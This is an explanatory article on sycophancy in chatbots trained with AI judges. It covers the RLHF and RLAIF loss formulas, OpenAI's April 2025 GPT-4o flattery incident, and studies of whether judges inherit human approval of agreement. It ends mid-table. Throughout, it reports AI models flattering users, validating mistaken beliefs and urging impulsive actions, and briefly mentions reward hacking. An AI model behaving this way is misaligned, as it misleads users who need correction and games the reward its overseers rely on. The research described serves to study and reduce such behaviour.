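# Indirect return of user approval through AI judges trained on human feedback

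## How an AI judge comes to supply the reward

Indirect return of user approval is a possible side effect of training chatbots with AI judges. Developers shape a language model by rewarding answers that people like, and people sometimes like to hear that they are right. One remedy is to have a second language model, the AI judge, compare or score the answers in place of users. But developers may have already tuned that judge on human approval. If it still scores flattering answers higher, the new model learns to please its users even though no user rated it. How likely this is varies by training method and depends mostly on which model does the judging and what its developers trained it to prefer.

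### Preference training

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three steps that turn it into one. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good example answers.

In the second step people compare answers. For a prompt x the model writes two of them, and a rater marks one as better (y⁺) and the other as worse (y⁻). A reward model r then learns from many such comparisons to give every answer a number. It does so by minimising this loss:

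L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the comparisons. If the two answers get equal scores, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the answer the rater chose scores 2 points higher, σ is about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Training therefore raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other. The formula has no term for accuracy, so being accurate raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters noticed the accuracy and cared about it.

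The third step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy because it amounts to a probability distribution over answers, writes answers to new prompts; the reward model scores them; and the algorithm shifts probability towards the kinds of answer that score well. Lee and colleagues maximise

J = E[ (1 − β) · r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model) ]

where the KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty discourages reward hacking, in which a policy finds odd text that scores highly and reads badly. With β at 0.05, the value in their experiments, the reward does most of the steering. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

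### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. Suppose a user writes that she has influenza and plans to ask her doctor for antibiotics. Praising the plan would be sycophantic, because influenza is a virus and antibiotics act on bacteria. If she had written that antibiotics are useless against influenza, "you're right" would be the correct reply. A count of how often a model agrees therefore doesn't measure sycophancy unless it also accounts for whether the user was right.

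Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses a looser definition, a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". That describes an aim, which nobody can observe in a transcript, whereas behaviour can be checked against the facts. Focusing on behaviour also suggests a measurement, the agreement gap. For prompts in which the user is mistaken, this is the average reward for answers that agree with the user minus the average reward for answers that correct the user. A positive gap means that the reward pushes the policy towards sycophancy on those prompts, whether the reward came from people or an AI judge.

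### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human raters are one possible source of such a gap. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human preference data tends to favour answers that match the user's views over accurate ones. A user who rates a reply to her own opinion has a stake in the conversation that a hired rater usually lacks.

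OpenAI put users in that position when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Approval returned directly here, because the person whose view was at stake graded the answer and that grade entered the reward.

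OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour more agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It also suspected other changes, including those to memory and the freshness of the data, and it reported no training run that left out only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal consisted of, so an outsider cannot tell whether people or a model supplied it.

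User approval also helped the update pass review. OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare reactions to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday and began a full rollback on the Monday. In its first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

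### A model in the rater's place

If users click to approve answers that agree with them, a developer might prefer a grader with no opinion of its own to defend. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to give an existing language model two answers and instructions for judging them, much as one would brief a human rater. Its sample prompt, taken from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, lists criteria including helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Such written criteria are called a rubric. This one contains no warning about answers that side with a mistaken user.

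Training on the verdicts of such a judge is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as the textbook, describes RLAIF as replacing P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second, with an AI proxy, P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). The loss and the reinforcement learning can stay the same.

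Whether user approval can influence the reward through an AI judge depends first on whether the judge is approval-trained, meaning that its developers had already tuned it on human preferences. A model straight from pretraining is not approval-trained. It also depends on the judge's prompt, because a judge cannot reward agreement with an opinion that the prompt leaves out. If people still supply some of the labels, their approval can also influence the reward directly, which makes any effect of the judge harder to isolate.

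Researchers at the AI company Anthropic made the first attempt at RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wanted a helpful and harmless assistant, without asking people to label harmful answers. They began with a model trained by RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone. This helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful content, critiqued each answer under one of 16 written principles (the "constitution"), and then revised it. It repeated the critique and revision until each prompt had four revisions. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The fine-tuned model was the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

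For that second stage, the policy wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge received the conversation, one principle drawn at random and the two answers as options A and B, and the probabilities it assigned to the two letters became the label. In the main variant of Constitutional AI, the judge was a pretrained language model with no preference training. Bai and colleagues also ran a chain-of-thought variant, in which the judge wrote out its reasons before the verdict. For this they used the helpful RLHF model, which had been trained on human approval, because it typically reasons better in writing. The reasoning judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent, so the team clamped them to between 40 and 60 per cent, which weakened each label without changing which answer it favoured.

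The AI judge replaced people only in labelling harmlessness. People still judged helpfulness, so the reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons as well as 182,831 by the AI judge. Human approval therefore influenced the reward directly, even where the judge was a pretrained model with no further training. It had also influenced the starting policy, through the helpful model that wrote the critiques, revisions and sample answers. Someone who found flattery in an assistant trained this way would need further tests before attributing it to the judge.

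In both variants, the judge's prompt contained the whole conversation, including any claims the user had made, but the question was about harm rather than whether the user was right. Under one principle, the judge picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, and politeness and friendliness are close to flattery. Bai and colleagues noticed that over-trained models could attach boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. In the published example, though, the model flatly rejects the question's racist premise before comforting the user, so the excessive validation accompanies a correction. The paper does not attribute this validation to the judge's earlier tuning.

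Lee and colleagues, at Google, went further and had the judge label all the comparisons for the reward model. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Their main judge was the large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and the policy was the extra-small version. Google had tuned this "off-the-shelf" judge to follow instructions but had not trained it with reinforcement learning, so it is a poor example of an approval-trained judge. Instruction tuning can still teach a model some human preferences if people wrote or selected the example answers.

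The researchers gave the judge a text and two candidate answers, then read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Because the order of the candidates affected the result, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. For the dialogue tasks, the text was the conversation so far, so a user's stated opinion would have been part of the prompt. Summarisation gives little occasion for flattery, because a summary can misreport the post's author but is not a reply to him.

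People wrote none of these labels, but they influenced the judge indirectly. Lee and colleagues tried up to eleven judging prompts per task and used the one whose labels agreed best with existing human labels. For helpful dialogue, the best prompt matched the human choice 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for the plainest prompt. If raters favour flattery, this procedure selects for prompts that lead the judge to favour it too, but the 1.3-point difference leaves little room for selection.

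On held-out human comparisons of helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels matched the human preference 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the one trained on human labels. Human evaluators still preferred the two resulting policies to the fine-tuned baseline at similar rates, 63 per cent for RLAIF and 64 per cent for RLHF. For harmless dialogue, 88 per cent of the RLAIF policy's answers were rated harmless, compared with 76 per cent of the RLHF policy's. None of these figures separates flattery from other reasons for liking an answer, so the similar preference rates could come from two equally sycophantic policies or from two honest ones.

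The same team also tried a shorter route, direct RLAIF, which does away with the reward model. The judge gives each answer a score from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the probability-weighted average

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10,

which the researchers then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. For helpful dialogue the judging prompt asked about helpfulness and honesty together. The judge here was the extra-small PaLM 2, the very checkpoint from which the policy started, and human evaluators preferred the trained policy to that starting point 66 per cent of the time. The judge itself stayed fixed while the policy changed.

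Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change too. One model both writes answers and judges them, and after each round of training the improved model does both. They started from the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset that human annotators had ranked highest.

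To create training data for the judge, a fine-tuned model wrote scored evaluations of other answers from the dataset. An evaluation was kept only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. After some rebalancing, 1,630 training examples remained. The resulting judge is approval-trained in a plain sense, since it learned to judge from evaluations that agreed with human rankings.

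From then on no person supplied a label. In each round the model wrote four answers to a new prompt and scored each of them three times out of 5, and the highest and lowest scorers formed a training pair. Yuan and colleagues trained on the pairs by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. The first round of self-judgement produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. (A fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new prompts.)

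The judging prompt showed the user's instruction above the answer, so the judge could consider any opinion the user had stated there. Its rubric awarded points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, with the last point for an answer "impeccably tailored to the user's question". It had no separate point for factual correctness; the closest it came was a phrase about expert knowledge.

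The method worked by the measures that Yuan and colleagues chose. The second-round model won 55.5 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons with the first-round model and lost 11.7 per cent, and the third won 47.7 per cent against the second and lost 12.5 per cent. But GPT-4, another language model, evaluated those comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues measured how well the models themselves judged by their agreement with human rankings. If those rankings lean towards flattery, a judge that came to lean the same way would score higher.

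### What developers disclose about current judges

All three papers identify the model that acted as judge. The documents that accompany commercial models disclose less. OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-4o lists many reward signals used in reinforcement learning, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules and liked by users, but it does not identify who or what assesses each one.

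After the rollback, OpenAI used a reward signal to train its models to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the scores as the reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI does not say in this passage whether people or a model assigned the scores during training.

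OpenAI is more open about AI graders in evaluation. The same card describes language models that check answers for unsafe content and factual errors. Human assessors agreed with the fact-checking grader on 75 per cent of claims. In its card for the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that it automatically labelled answers to replayed user conversations as a check before release. Neither description establishes whether the same graders also supplied rewards.

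According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the later training stages aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's constitution. Anthropic also reports there that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks, so human preferences remain part of the process in some form. The card's account of the training process mentions synthetic data from other models but no AI judge, and it does not explain how the constitution is turned into a reward. The 2022 paper cannot supply these details, because its two variants used judges with opposite training histories.

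## The argument that approval returns, and the views against it

The argument that user approval can return through an AI judge has five premises:

1. Human ratings favour flattery. People who compare answers choose the one that sides with the user more often than its accuracy warrants.
2. Tuning on those ratings gives the future judge the same preference.
3. The judge applies that preference when it scores another model's answers.
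4. The resulting reward changes the policy, which learns to flatter more.
5. The changed policy, once it serves as judge, passes the preference on to the next model.

Suppose raters compare two answers to the user with influenza who plans to ask for antibiotics. One praises her plan and the other explains why antibiotics won't help, and too many raters choose the praise. A developer tunes a model on these and thousands of similar choices, then uses it to compare a new model's answers to other mistaken users. The judge tends to pick the agreeable answers, and training on its choices makes the new model more agreeable, though no person rated that model's answers. If the new model then replaces the old judge, the same thing can happen to a third model.

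Premises 1 to 4 are enough to show that approval returns once. If any of them is false, the argument fails, for example when the judge's prompt leaves out the user's opinion. Premise 5 concerns only repetition and doesn't specify how strong the effect is. It holds whether each judge passes on half of its preference or double, but the preference would fade over successive judges in the first case and grow in the second. Someone can therefore accept that approval returns but deny that it compounds.

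The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is easy to overlook. Preference tuning mainly teaches a model how to answer people, whereas a judge compares two answers and picks the better one. A tactful teacher can praise a pupil's essay and still give it a low mark. Similarly, a model might flatter users in conversation but prefer the answer that corrects them when it acts as a judge.

### Who defends which part

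No published work appears to defend all five premises. The argument combines premises that different people have defended separately, and not all of them would accept the others.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued for the first part of the chain. They found that human preference data favours responses that match the user's views, and argued that a preference model (their name for a reward model) trained partly on such data sometimes does the same. They did not argue that an AI judge would pass this preference on. They cited Constitutional AI as an example of training that goes beyond unaided ratings by non-experts, and so treated AI feedback as a possible solution.

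Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cover more of the chain. They give mathematical conditions under which raters' bias produces a reward that favours agreement, and under which optimising that reward makes the policy more sycophantic. They reason that optimisation can strengthen a tendency in the reward but cannot create one, so the tendency must originate in the reward and, before that, in the ratings. Their reward model is fitted directly to human comparisons, but an AI judge can be further from the raters. The ratings may train a reward model, which trains a chatbot, which then acts as judge, so evidence about the reward model may not apply to the chatbot.

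*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models used as evaluators chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. This only partly supports premise 3, because the researchers measured the evaluators' preferences but not how those preferences arose.

*The Narcissus Hypothesis* comes closest to the whole argument. It proposes that "recursive alignment", through human feedback and model-written text, pushes models towards agreeable or flattering answers. This includes the approval, the flattery and the repetition, but the channel it adds to human feedback is training text, not the judge's verdicts that the argument here requires. An informal engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *The RLAIF Doom Loop* (2026), describes a judge and repeated rounds, but the bias it warns of is the judge's preference for its own style.

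### The case for compounding

Some writers expect incentives to make each generation of models more flattering than the last. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University blog post, describes a loop that needs no AI judge. Users rate validation highly, so training rewards it. The more validating model attracts more use and more positive feedback, so the next generation flatters more.

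*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more careful version of the argument, although its experiments supported it only under some conditions. Users may favour traits such as sycophancy or emotional warmth, and regular use of chatbots may shift their preferences towards whatever the chatbots already do. Developers often update their models on fresh preference data or A/B tests. If all of this holds, each update fits the model to preferences that the previous update changed.

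Roe and colleagues concede that users may stop liking a trait once it becomes extreme. An AI judge might remove that limit, because the judge's standard can shift with the behaviour when each trained model becomes the next judge. tianpan.co describes such a shift in style. A language model assigns the highest probability to text like its own, so a policy trained on its verdicts does best by imitating it, and the damage becomes visible only over many rounds. The same reasoning would apply to flattery if flattery is part of the judge's style. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports a related pattern without retraining, in which language models increasingly overrated their own work as they revised it over ten rounds of self-feedback.

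A preference can persist without growing, so compounding needs a further mechanism. The most plausible one is that reinforcement learning favors the answers that score highest. Even a judge with a mild preference for flattery can therefore produce a policy that flatters more than the judge would in its own answers. If that policy becomes the next judge, and if a model that writes more flattery also rewards more of it, the next round starts with a stronger preference.

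### The case for fading or levelling off

A model can copy a tendency without strengthening it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers in which nurses and doctors look the same, and two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A classifier that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, and training on its labels makes the imbalance worse, but one that picks labels at random in the existing proportions leaves the imbalance unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto prove that bias stays within a fixed limit over any number of rounds if models reproduce their training data closely enough and people keep adding their own labels.

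The comparison with preference training is imperfect. Reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring answers, so it resembles the classifier that always picks the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto also treat human labels as the standard and measure bias as distance from them, so fresh human labels bring the models back to that standard. If human ratings favour flattery, adding more of them would stop the preference for flattery from growing unchecked but would also keep reintroducing it.

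Experiments led Roe and colleagues to a similar expectation. They call repeated finetuning "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it changes little. In their preference training, traits grew reliably only when each round continued from the previous round's model. When each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly persisted or faded. On their account, a developer can avoid most of the danger by limiting continual training. Growth also usually came with a loss of coherence, which Roe and colleagues see as a natural deterrent because a developer would probably notice a model that writes badly. However, their experiments marked the newer model's outputs as preferred rather than having a judge choose between answers.

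Flattery could also stop growing because the model's answers no longer vary enough. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in behaviour depends on how mixed the starting model's answers are. If a model almost always corrects mistaken users, or almost always agrees with them, there are few alternative answers for training to favour. Growing flattery would eventually reach this limit, but by then the model would be agreeing with mistaken users almost every time.

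Both sides can accept that user approval returns once. Whether it then grows may depend less on any general law than on how a particular developer trains its models, especially on whether each round of training starts over.

### The case against human approval as the main source

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the argument's starting point, that preference training makes models sycophantic. They object that earlier work attributing sycophancy to this training rarely checked whether the models were already sycophantic before it. When they tested three open model families after each training stage, sycophancy was largely in place by the end of instruction tuning. They would look for its causes mainly in pretraining text and in the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which make up far more of the training data than preference comparisons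 do.

Pretraining alone could plausibly teach a model to agree with users. A text that opens with one opinion usually continues to express it, so a model that predicts text well will often agree with a user's opinion even if no rater has approved of such agreement. Sharma and colleagues, who attributed sycophancy partly to human preferences, acknowledged that the model they studied was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

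Yang and colleagues argue that blaming sycophancy on users' preferences puts the fault on users, even though developers choose the training data and tend to gain when a sycophantic model keeps people engaged.

Human comparisons may also be less biased than premise 1 supposes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak preference for validating answers in three datasets, often strongest where the user deserved agreement. But they point out that such data could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. A judge trained on raters who mostly approved of warranted agreement could then learn to favor flattery, so a version of premise 2 could hold even if premise 1 is weak.

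If Yang and colleagues are right about the source, the policy may still learn flattery from an AI judge's rewards, but most of what the judge passes on would not be human approval. Switching to a judge with no preference training would then achieve little.

Defenders of the argument can reply that Yang and colleagues measured how models answer users, which leaves open how preference training affects the same models as judges. Supervised fine-tuning can also carry human approval. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their self-rewarding model on the answers that annotators had ranked highest. Developers also increasingly fine-tune on text written by models, as Roe and colleagues note, and those models may already have learned to please. Some of the apparent effect of example answers could therefore come from earlier human approval. The reward still matters even when flattery has another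 origin, because a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, as Sharma and colleagues observe.

### The case for the judge's instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, to write rubrics for judging values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics defined the value as agreement. The rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that challenge the user's position, and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge that follows such criteria will reward flattery even if it never learned to do so from human ratings.

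In their experiment, each value had one rubric that favoured it and another that favoured its opposite, and the judge's training history was the same for both. The policies trained under the favouring rubrics were still somewhat more sycophantic. Instructions can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues placed a user's request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same preference model selected less sycophantic answers. A developer persuaded by this evidence would rewrite the rubric before looking for a new judge.

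Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately selected values likely to cause trouble, so their results do not show that rubrics in actual use often cause sycophancy. Another twenty values, chosen at random, had effects in both directions. The researchers also did not compare judges with different training histories, so they showed that instructions matter, but not that they matter more than training.

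The contrast is also less clear because a language model, Claude Opus, wrote the rubrics, and Anthropic reports using human preferences to train its models. If that training led Claude Opus to equate support with agreement, approval returned through the rubric itself. The everyday meaning of "supportive" could explain the rubric's wording just as well.

### A biased judge and an inherited bias

If an approval-trained judge gives flattering answers higher scores, that would fit the argument, but it would also fit several other explanations. The judge may have learned in pretraining that a stated opinion is usually followed by agreement. Its rubric may reward friendliness. Or it may favour warm, fluent prose in general, in which case it would score a warm correction just as highly. In each of these cases, the policy can learn from the judge's bias, but the bias did not come from human approval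 of flattery.

An example from Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrates how a preference for warmth can be mistaken for a preference for sycophancy. A user asks about the health benefits of regular exercise, and the "sycophantic" answer congratulates the user on an "insightful question". The user has made no claim, so the answer can't be endorsing a mistake. The questions Bharadwaj and colleagues used in their tests do express opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, but many of these have no correct answer against which to check the reply.

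Their results also fit poorly with the idea that the evaluators simply copied human taste. Reward models trained on preference data chose the sycophantic answers about as often as human raters did, and evaluators that had only copied human taste should have done the same. Instead, the language models used as evaluators chose those answers much more often. Tuning may have exaggerated the human taste for them, or the excess may come from somewhere else. The evaluators were commercial models such as GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot inspect their training to find out which.

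A claim of inheritance is a claim about what tuning changed. Let G be the judge's agreement gap on a fixed set of answers, under a fixed rubric. Then

change due to tuning = G(after preference tuning) − G(before preference tuning).

In a hypothetical case where the gap was 0.30 before tuning and 0.40 after, the finished judge has a clear bias, but tuning accounts for only a quarter of it. If the gap instead rose from −0.20 to 0, the finished judge would look neutral even though tuning had erased a useful preference for correcting people.

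Even this difference may not be due to approval of flattery, because preference tuning also changes other things, such as how closely a model follows a rubric. A stricter test would tune two copies of the same model, one on ordinary human comparisons and the other on comparisons adjusted so that flattery had no advantage. Any difference between their agreement gaps would be the part inherited from human approval of flattery.

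Which explanation is correct matters to the developer, though not to the person who gets bad advice. Choosing a judge without preference training could remove an inherited bias, but it wouldn't fix a rubric that rewards deference.

### The questions in dispute

The views differ on four questions. The first is whether human ratings favour flattery when the user is wrong, and how much of a judge's preference they explain alongside pretraining, example answers and the rubric. The second is whether a model that flatters people in conversation also rewards flattery when it grades another model. The third is how much any extra reward for agreement affects the policy, since it competes with everything else the judge scores. The fourth is whether a trained model that becomes the next judge favours flattery more than its predecessor did, equally or less.

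## Do human ratings put flattery into the judge?

An AI judge can inherit a preference for flattery from human ratings only if flattering answers tend to get higher ratings. Some researchers have examined which answers people chose in comparisons. Others have tested models saved at successive stages of training to see whether sycophancy rises after training on such comparisons. People showed a modest preference for agreement, but the models were mostly sycophantic before they were trained on comparisons.

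### Which answers raters chose

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They took 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the worker's choice:

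P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ αᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. A weight of about 0.24 means an answer with more of the feature wins 56 per cent of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. No single feature had a larger effect than this gain of about 6 percentage points over an even chance.

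The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of the workers' choices on held-out pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 per cent, so the 23 features captured most of what a large model could learn about these raters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

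The regression estimates all the weights together, so it can partly separate agreement from qualities that often accompany it, such as empathy. But it cannot distinguish flattery from warranted agreement, because both count towards the same weight.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that explained the error. Five workers judged each pair without access to the internet. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. A misconception counted as harder if Claude 2, an Anthropic model, rated it as more likely to be true.

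These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing replies did not flatter them. They chose the wrong answers because they found them convincing. These answers were unusually convincing because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The experiment therefore shows that disinterested raters can reward a well-written falsehood, but not how often they do so in ordinary preference data.

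The preference model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic reply 45 per cent of the time. Much of the 95 per cent may therefore reflect a preference for fuller answers.

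### Whether the user deserved agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed the gap in the regression by assessing the user's claim as well as the reply. Their grader, a language model with written instructions and worked examples, first labels the claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples and expert labels on 92.9 per cent of another 99.

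The team applied this grader to three datasets of human comparisons. For HH-RLHF, crowd workers were told to choose as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote between answers to their own prompts, and the answers usually come from two different models. Community Alignment collected choices among four answers from annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. In all, the researchers graded 41,783 instances that contained at least one claim by the user.

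Their main measure is the probability that the preferred answer is more agreeable than the alternative, minus the probability that it is less agreeable. The table gives this margin in percentage points, first for all claims and then for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
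| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

The overall margins are small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in many comparisons (39.6 per cent in HH-RLHF, 51.8 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 69.8 per cent in Community Alignment). Excluding these ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. A model trained on either of the first two would learn from data that mildly but consistently favours agreement.

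In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer has its largest advantage when the user is right and almost none when the user makes an invalid moral claim, such as defending treating someone badly. This supports the view of Bhattacharjee and colleagues that people do not simply reward flattery. The Chatbot Arena results fit that view less well, because the advantage for invalid moral claims is 23.4 points, the largest in the table. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

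One likely reason is that Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas the HH-RLHF workers only imagined having written the request. The effect of stakes fits this explanation. As the consequences of the claim went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People may be more careful with someone else's serious problem than with their own. But the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions to raters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a personal stake.

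Unlike the earlier regression, the margins do not hold other qualities constant. If the more agreeable answer also tended to be longer or better written, people may have chosen it for that reason. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other features but not for whether the user was right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did the reverse. Premise 1 depends on how agreement affects raters' choices when the user is mistaken and the answers are otherwise equal, and neither analysis measures this.

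A third analysis, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), examines a broader behavior called social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. Its measures include emotional validation, reluctance to give direct guidance and acceptance of the user's framing of a problem. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found significantly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four preference datasets, but the differences were small. A validating answer can also be the right one, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as a count of agreement. Still, three teams using different definitions all found a lean in the same direction, and none found a large one overall.

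### How warranted agreement can teach a habit of agreeing

The effect on the judge could be large even if the margins on mistaken claims are small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of a general link between agreement and reward. An invented example shows how that link could form even if raters mostly prefer corrections when a user is wrong.

Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons, each between an answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. In 80 of them the user is right, and raters choose the agreeing answer 72 times. In the other 20 the user is wrong, and raters choose the correction 14 times and the agreeing answer 6 times. In total, raters choose the agreeing answer in 78 of the 100 comparisons.

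A reward model trained on these choices with the usual loss does best when the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters chose one over the other. If the model can recognise agreement but cannot tell whether the user is right, it learns a single difference for every prompt:

r(agree) − r(disagree) = ln(78 / 22) ≈ 1.27

If it can tell, it learns a separate difference for mistaken users:

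r(agree) − r(disagree) = ln(6 / 14) ≈ −0.85

The same ratings can therefore produce an agreement gap of +1.27 or −0.85 on mistaken users, depending on what the model knows. Real models fall in between because they recognise some errors and miss others. More careful raters alone would not solve the problem. If all 20 mistaken users had received a correction, agreement would still have won 72 comparisons out of 100, and the less knowledgeable model would still have learned to reward it.

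The misconception experiment is consistent with this account, since the preference model chose the sycophantic reply most often on misconceptions that Claude 2 found plausible. But human raters were also less reliable on those misconceptions, so the preference model may have learned their mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment tested rubrics for AI judges. They did not train a model on the human comparisons to see whether the general habit appears.

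The direction of the effect depends on the mix of prompts. If most users in a dataset were wrong and raters usually favored responses that corrected them, the same process would teach the judge to favor disagreement in general. A developer who knows only that the raters were accurate cannot predict whether a judge has learned to favor agreement or disagreement.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

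Yang and colleagues argue that most sycophancy arises before preference training. They studied three model families whose developers publish the model saved after each training stage: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 (3 billion) from Hugging Face. All three went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation or a variant of it.

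The researchers ran three tests. In SycEval, a simulated user disputes the model's correct answer to a maths or medical question, and the score is how often the model then switches to a wrong answer. In the opinion test, a user describes his beliefs and asks the model to take a side. The score is the share of clear answers that side with him, so 50 per cent is neutral. The third test, based on ELEPHANT, averages four measures of social sycophancy in replies to requests for advice and to statements with built-in assumptions.

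The table shows the scores in per cent after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final model.

| Test | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
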